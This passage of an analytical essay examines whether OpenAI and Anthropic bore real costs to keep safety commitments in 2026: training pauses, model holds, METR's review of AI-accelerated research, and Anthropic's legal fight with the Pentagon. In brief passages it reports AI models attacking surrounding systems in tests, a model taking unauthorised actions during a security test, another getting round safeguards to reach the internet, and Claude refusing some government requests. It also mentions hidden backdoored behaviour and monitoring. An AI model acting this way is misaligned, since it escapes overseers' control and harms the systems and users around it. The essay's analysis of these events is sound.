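These stoppages were partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and some work on Astra went on under the new rules. On 18 August, however, OpenAI said that "a significant number of workloads" were still waiting. The larger runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, not the version it was about to sell.

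A strict reader could object that "halt further development" means halting all development. OpenAI could answer that until 1 September it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. When it did reach a Critical finding, it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so the formal designation stopped no work. But OpenAI had started restricting Astra 25 days earlier, on weaker evidence, which is what one would want from a company that takes an uncertain test seriously.

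The standard for restarting is a bigger problem, because OpenAI wrote it while trying to meet it and then judged that it had succeeded. It did publish some evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch those. It also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, which set very hard tasks and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

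These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results. In case it had judged wrongly, it at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

OpenAI lost time, computing power and some usefulness to customers because of the pause, but it did not put a money figure on these losses. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference is running a model rather than updating it), though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

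The limits burden customers as well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will prevent some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws. The safeguards may also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

But OpenAI never suggested that it might cancel the model. Three days after the first announcement, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company would eventually release Astra. The delay did not make the model outdated either. According to the research group Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, GPT-6 Astra had held the record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it that month.

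### Did the framework cause the pause?

The Hugging Face incident seems to have caused the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported his remark on 30 July, a week before OpenAI announced anything about Astra. OpenAI's September account also said the pause came in the aftermath of the incident.

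OpenAI imposed the 7 August restrictions on Astra, by contrast, because of test results, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. The long hold on the largest run could have come from either the incident or the evidence about Astra, since OpenAI's August post named both, along with rapid progress in its internal research.

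*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause five months earlier, but on a rough comparison it seems to have stopped for at least as long as OpenAI did. This suggests that a frightening incident can make a company pause even when its framework doesn't require it to.

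OpenAI's framework is still useful, because the Astra restrictions did not require a break-in to begin, and a company that waits for an incident will sometimes wait too long. Most likely, the incident stopped the training, and the framework determined how OpenAI treated Astra once work resumed. Without the July incident, the framework would presumably still have led to some restrictions, but it is much less clear that OpenAI would have held back its largest run.

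Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

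### Anthropic's biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic faced a similar question more than a year before Astra. Its policy required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards switched on. It said at the time that it had not established that the model had reached the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out. OpenAI later used the same standard of proof.

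Anthropic added classifiers to prevent misuse. These are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers about such weapons. It also tightened its internal security to prevent theft of the model's weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. The weights are so large that copying them under this limit would take a long time, which would give staff a better chance of noticing a theft.

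Anthropic did not have to pause, since the safeguards were ready at launch. The main burden on the company was the continuing restrictions on its product. In *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and rivals sometimes use them in sales pitches against Anthropic. Amodei also said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

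Anthropic could sell the model once it added a filter, so it had a strong commercial reason to build one. The episode is therefore better evidence that thresholds can get safeguards built on time than that Anthropic would have given up the launch without them. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard by excluding more insiders from the threats it covered, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the earlier version.

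### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the company to withhold a model that was good at them. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale anyway, and let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use it.

Amodei later gave the dates in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin, he said Anthropic first had models of this class in February but waited until June to put them on general sale, when it had built better protections against their use in cyberattacks. He wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

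If that is right, the delay set Anthropic back about four months, more than any other completed delay did. But the estimate is Amodei's, and he gave it while defending the company against a critic. The hold is more certain to have reduced Anthropic's sales than to have slowed its research, because a developer can keep using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

Anthropic may have had less flattering reasons for holding Mythos back. It may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, which would also have led it to start with a few partners. It could have wanted the publicity that comes from calling a model too dangerous to sell, or feared being blamed if criminals used Mythos in a major attack. None of these possibilities rules out the explanation Amodei gave.

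The hold gave defenders a limited head start. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. A single developer probably can't gain much more time by withholding a product, though defenders can fix many flaws in eight months.

When OpenAI slowed Astra that August, Axios suggested it might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. That could be true only of slowing a model's development, because Anthropic had already delayed a general release over cyber concerns.

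### The AI research threshold

Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if, among other things, it observes AI doubling the overall pace of progress, or expects it to. The dispute over whether Anthropic was close to this threshold began well before the company declared it met.

In May 2026 METR (2026), the model-testing organisation, published a review of what Anthropic had written on the subject in its February Risk Report. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research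 substantially before it automated research fully.

Anthropic then invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 5 November, METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

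Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

METR's estimate does not settle whether the threshold had been crossed, because the two measure progress differently. METR looked at well-specified tasks, which may be where AI improves fastest, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. If other abilities are lagging, METR's figure overstates overall progress. The difference in baselines has the opposite effect. Anthropic's threshold compares progress with what it would have been without significant help from AI, but AI was already giving some help during METR's base period. If that help had, hypothetically,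 made progress 10 per cent faster, twice the base rate would be 2.2 times the unaided rate. Anthropic could therefore reasonably say that it had not yet observed a doubling, though a critic could reasonably disagree.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers accelerate, which is plausible, since a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help others do the same. Such an account would also be a valuable trade secret, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to redact it. METR did see the redacted evidence, though, and its two critical reviews suggest that it was not simply approving whatever Anthropic wrote.

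The declaration triggered the plan for such models, which includes closer logging and more security research. It also triggered the duty to let an outsider review heavy redactions in Anthropic's own Risk Reports, though not in METR's assessment. It did not oblige Anthropic to stop training. The promise in Appendix A to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead was unlikely to apply, since Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

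Declaring the threshold met therefore placed little direct burden on Anthropic, and the company had other reasons to do it. Companies selling shares can face lawsuits for leaving out important facts, and METR had just published an estimate that made it awkward to say nothing. Some investors may have welcomed the news that progress was accelerating. Anthropic also based the declaration on expectations, so it did not have to say when, if ever, its existing models had crossed the threshold. The company still deserves credit for letting METR assess it, because otherwise the public would have had only Anthropic's word on its rate of progress.

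### The pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a large body of data. Its policy did not require the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph from Amodei's essay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

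Several news reports described the training delay as a pause in releasing a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying its latest model's public release by six weeks. But the essay describes a release pause separately, and the six weeks refer to the training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also opens with the release but later describes the training delay correctly. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes between the measures.

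| Measure | What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until it improved the classifiers that catch misuse |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While it continued testing and strengthened monitoring |
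| Waiting period, as an experiment | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable | The first 14 days |

Eadicicco was therefore right to report a release pause, but its extent is unclear. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had pushed back "some model launches", and the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as recently as 9 November.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, given how close together the leading companies are. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up almost half its lead. Smaller-scale research is continuing, however, and in a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring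 and safeguards. These transfers may well set Anthropic back more than the delay, because the chips set aside for a postponed training run can do other work in the meantime, while the transferred staff are no longer building models.

The critics mostly thought the delay was too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used the group's model to estimate its effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is much smaller than the six-week delay because research continues in the meantime and improves the eventual training run.

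In the forecasting model, the 14-day waiting period caused a longer delay. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Each newly trained model would have to wait before it could speed up work on its successor, so the delays would add up. Lifland's figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and a different model could easily give a week instead of two days. But the estimate for the pretraining delay would have to be too low by a factor of fourteen or more for that delay to postpone the danger by the full six weeks.

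Amodei is counting what Anthropic loses to its rivals through a delay, while Lifland is counting how much time the world gains to prepare. A delay can set the company back a lot and still do very little for everyone else, so the size of a company's sacrifice may not show how much a safety measure helped.

Others doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably blow the whistle if the company were using a public announcement as cover for racing ahead. Anthropic's internal schedule from October would make the first commenter's suspicion easy to test, but outsiders don't have it.

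Anthropic also had reasons besides safety to announce something. Improving the security of its weights protects its own property, and its relations with the AI safety community had become very bad. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by outside pressure that is not obvious.

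### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, at $106.45. A Korean market report, 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, says the company's market value rose by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion. The rise does not by itself show that investors reward safety.

The evidence for that is weak. The shares had already risen 10.98 per cent on the previous trading day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026), before Amodei published the essay. Based on the two closing prices, they were at about $82.80 before that rise, just under the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them, so some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. Technology shares in general also rose on the Monday, with Alphabet up 7.4 per cent.

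Other news may also have lifted Anthropic's shares. 정 relays a Reuters report that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and several cybersecurity companies' shares jumped by around 10 per cent. Traders who saw the discovery as proof of Anthropic's technical lead would have had a reason to buy its shares unrelated to the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan, so more than half of the day's gain came later.

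Some investors may have thought that the delay made Anthropic more trustworthy. Others may have agreed with Lifland that it would change very little. Either view would keep the price high, so a one-day rise can't show which one investors held. But the rise is evidence against the claim that shareholders will immediately punish any company that slows down. That makes it harder for executives to argue that they would love to wait but investors won't let them.

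### How much the companies gave up

No company has yet permanently given up a frontier model because of a danger threshold. Anthropic sold Opus 4 with safeguards, withheld Mythos from most customers for about four months before selling it, and has a provisional date for training its next model. OpenAI released Astra. In the keep, break or rewrite model, the companies gave up little by keeping the limit each time because they could build safeguards they considered adequate within weeks or months.

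The companies were also under unusually little competitive pressure in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training after the July incidents, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by stopping alone. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. A company that paused could therefore expect praise from its own staff. The November delay is a somewhat harder test because Anthropic announced it alone, but OpenAI's leaders called for limits on AI development the same day.

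Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has faced the case that worried people when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, a model that needs safeguards nobody can build for years. OpenAI's framework would then require an open-ended halt, while rivals trained larger models and OpenAI kept paying for chips it could not fully use. A company that accepted a four-month delay might accept a two-year one, but the longer delay would hurt the company so much more that the short delays are weak evidence of what it would do.

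The record is also incomplete, because companies announce only the thresholds they decide they have reached. It leaves out any model that reached a threshold but whose developer judged it too leniently. METR's objections to Anthropic's February and August reports suggest that this can happen even at a company that publishes a lot. A late announcement also makes any restraint that follows it less effective.

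Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the original six-week delay, because staff, customers and shareholders now expect the training to start.

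## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and what it cost

OpenAI and Anthropic lost time when they delayed their models, but no customer retaliated. In February 2026, Anthropic kept two use limits despite objections from the US government, which could do far more to the company than take its business elsewhere. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

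### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version of the model, Claude Gov, and looser rules than other customers. They could use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

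Those two limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on Pentagon systems or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December Dario Amodei argued about the terms by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

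On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), issued a memo telling officials to extend the "any lawful use" term to every contract through which the department bought AI services. One subsection was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under the term, the military could use a model in any way the law allowed, even if the supplier's own usage policy prohibited it.

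Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

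Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) called the Pentagon's two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the same day that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest contract draft came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

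At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with military customers from renting computers to Anthropic.

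Michael wrote a four-page justification afterwards, on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday, and Anthropic received the letter on Wednesday. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but no deal followed. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

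### The government's case

The government first argues that decisions about military use of AI belong to officials who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. An "any lawful use" term leaves every existing law in place, and in the government's view, Anthropic wanted an additional veto that no citizen could overturn. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that also filed a brief on the government's side, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.

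A limit that looks narrow in a negotiation may also be hard to apply during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Suppose fifty drones approach a base and software has seconds to choose which to shoot down. The commander would have no time to call a supplier first. The contract could exempt that case, but nobody can list every such case in advance. A military that buys from dozens of suppliers also can't easily follow a different set of rules for each one.

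The government also makes a security argument, that a supplier that objects to a customer's work could change how the next version of its model behaves without saying so. Anthropic deliberately trains values into Claude, and a buyer can't determine those values by inspecting the model's weights. The America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with it to fix the problem.

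### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because of their unreliability, not on principle. Amodei wrote that partly autonomous weapons were vital to the defence of democracies and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, but he considered today's models "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets with no human involved. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable and that it had not accepted. The maker of a product usually knows more about its faults than the buyer does. An aircraft maker can state a plane's maximum load without taking over military decisions, although a commander may still decide that a war justifies exceeding it.

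Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently combining them for millions of people would have taken a huge number of analysts. AI can do it automatically, so a practice that was tolerable when it was laborious could become mass surveillance with no change in the law. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. He and Amodei could both be right if the Pentagon does not count searching purchased data as surveillance, but in that case limiting the Pentagon to "lawful" uses would give people very little protection.

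Someone committed to democracy might still object that Congress, not a software company, should close gaps in the law. I think most people would find this objection stronger against a company that tried to stop the government altogether than against one that declined to supply a tool. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and offered to help it switch.

This concession leaves the two sides with less to disagree about than their rhetoric suggests. Lin also found that the Pentagon was free to pick its suppliers. The argument about elected officials is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but a poor one for forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

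The security argument lost some ground in court. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, see what users typed, or change how the model behaved. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before use. The government then shifted to the risk that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version. Testing can miss deliberately hidden behaviour, so this worry has some basis, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic.

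### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the designation under a defence procurement law | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
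| Whose tampering counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended all three measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

In August Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could then win only by showing that it would have acted the same way even if Anthropic had not spoken.

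Lin found that it had not shown this. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years without complaint, and nobody there mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, had shown no sign of considering milder measures, which the law required, and had probably invented its reasons after the decision. Michael's "very close" email was hard to reconcile with his claim two days earlier that the company was an unacceptable threat. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude.

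The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into the model, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in a current overseas operation. (According to Lin, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.) Under the 2018 Act the risk can come from anybody, so the government did not have to prove hostility. 杨 reports in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫* that the majority did not dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive.

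Katsas rejected the free speech claim, writing that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The rulings conflict partly because the two designations were made under different statutes. Government lawyers made this point a week after Lin's decision, when they told the appeals court that the designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the judges also disagreed about why the government acted, which the difference in statutes does not explain.

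The ultimatum supports Katsas's view. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the designation unless it signed, and he did not ask it to keep quiet. His January memo also applied to every AI supplier, regardless of what its executives had written. However, a refused contract term explains only why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own supply chain, not why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing for those wider measures, which the appeals court was not reviewing.

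On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and there was no sign of a decision by early December.

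Anthropic therefore remains excluded from Pentagon work under the 2018 Act, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide order and the ban on all commercial dealings. The government had already given up some of the wider ban in March, when its lawyers told Lin that Pentagon contractors could still use Claude for other customers' work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

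### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, and it is unclear when Anthropic lost it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but the government told Lin months later that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin attributed this to her order of 26 March, which had restored the earlier position.

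The known damage among other customers is modest. One partner that paid Anthropic several million dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had fears or doubts about dealing with it, but this does not show that they cancelled.

The forecasts were much larger. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) gave an even larger figure, but that was the amount at stake, not the amount Anthropic had lost.

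Anthropic had a reason to give Judge Lin a high estimate of the harm, since it was asking her to prevent it, but it also had a reason to reassure its customers. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told them on 5 March that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. The estimate and the assurance may both be true, because a few large customers can bring in much of a company's revenue and because Hegseth's announcement went further than the formal designation. The appeals court was less worried than Lin. In refusing to suspend the designation in April, it called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, MeriTalk reports.

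The amount Anthropic risked in February is a better measure of its commitment than the amount it eventually lost. Suppose its executives thought there was a one-in-three chance that the full ban would survive in court and cost the company $3 billion. (Both figures are invented, but the second is consistent with "multiple billions".) The expected loss from the ban would be $1 billion. Losing the whole contract as well would bring the expected cost of refusing to $1.2 billion, six times the contract's value. In the keep, break or rewrite model, the threat of retaliation raised the cost of keeping the limit far above the value of the contract.

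### What Anthropic gained

The clearest gain was public attention. On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US chart, ahead of ChatGPT, according to an article by Barbara Booth that LightSource reposted. But the chart doesn't show how many people downloaded the app, and those who did may never pay for it. At $20 a month, a subscriber brings in $240 a year, so Anthropic would need about 417,000 new subscribers who stayed to replace $100 million a year, and more than eight million to replace $2 billion.

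Investors did not desert the company either.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Valuation of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Around the time of the dispute | | $380 billion |
| 28 May | Raised $65 billion from private investors | $965 billion |
| 18 November | Priced its first public share sale at $83 a share | $1.5 trillion |

The first figure comes from Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*, the second from Anthropic (2026) and the third from Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The third depends on how many shares are counted. The Korean market report's figure of $1.42 trillion is lower than Oreskovic's, although the shares by then cost 28 per cent more, so it must be based on a smaller share count. On that count, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, or roughly three times its February value instead of four.

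Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the offering then bought all the extra shares they had an option on, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion (1.127 billion shares at $83).

Government lawyers cited Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that it had not suffered. Lin replied that her order had protected the company for most of that time, and that nothing suggested it would escape harm if she lifted the order. The valuation is equally poor evidence that refusing helped Anthropic. Between February and November the company released much more capable models, and its coding tool, Claude Code, was already bringing in billions of dollars a year. Investors were also eager to buy shares in companies that had sided with the Pentagon. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June,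 and its subsidiary xAI had accepted terms like those Anthropic refused.

It seems the refusal did not ruin Anthropic and gave it a burst of free publicity. It is not known whether the refusal made the company money overall. Daily figures for paying subscribers before and after 27 February, compared with its rivals' figures, would help a lot in answering this, as would a survey asking new business customers why they chose Claude.

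### Conviction or publicity?

Axios reports that Pentagon officials saw Amodei's public statement as an attempt to impress his own employees and engineers at rival companies, and felt that he should have left more quietly if he only wanted to leave.

This explanation seems incomplete, because Anthropic had the same two limits in its Pentagon terms well before the dispute became public. Amodei defended them by email for weeks before the first news reports, in exchanges Lin described as respectful. Anthropic therefore does better on the secrecy test than Google, which withdrew from Project Maven only after its staff protested in public.

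On the other hand, Anthropic had no way to monitor compliance with the limits it was defending. If the Pentagon had signed and then broken them on a classified network, Anthropic might never have found out. There is little sign that it pressed for audit rights, though one would expect a company with a harm-based limit to do so. The limits may still have been useful, since government lawyers tend to take a signed contract seriously.

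Anthropic's public statements had also made it harder to back down by then. Amodei had said that he could not "in good conscience" agree, and after Hegseth's announcement Anthropic said that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The refusal after 27 February is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than Amodei's decision on 26 February, when he could still have signed.

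### How far the case generalises

The money directly at stake was small for Anthropic. If one group of customers accounted for billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue, $100 million a year was at most 5 per cent of the total and probably much less. Amodei also says the company had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The case would have been a harder test if the Pentagon's money had made up a fifth of Anthropic's income.

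The limits were also narrow. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions and was willing to support cyberattacks, operational planning and surveillance of foreigners. One of the two remaining limits protected only Americans, and the other might lapse once models became reliable enough. A company may find it much easier to keep two limits it has thought about for years than a long list of them.

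Anthropic was less firm about another commitment that week. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the pause commitment. Keeping the limits on military use meant losing a customer, while keeping the pause commitment might have meant falling behind every rival, so a purely self-interested company could have made both choices. Anthropic could answer that its argument against pausing while rivals continue doesn't apply to refusing to supply a weapon. Both explanations fit, and two decisions are too few to show which is right. A second public retreat in the same week might also have looked much worse than the first.

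Anthropic also had unusual protection. Lin suspended the measures within a month, before most contractors had decided how to respond. The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Most suppliers would not have a model the government wanted so much, or millions of consumers ready to download their products in sympathy.

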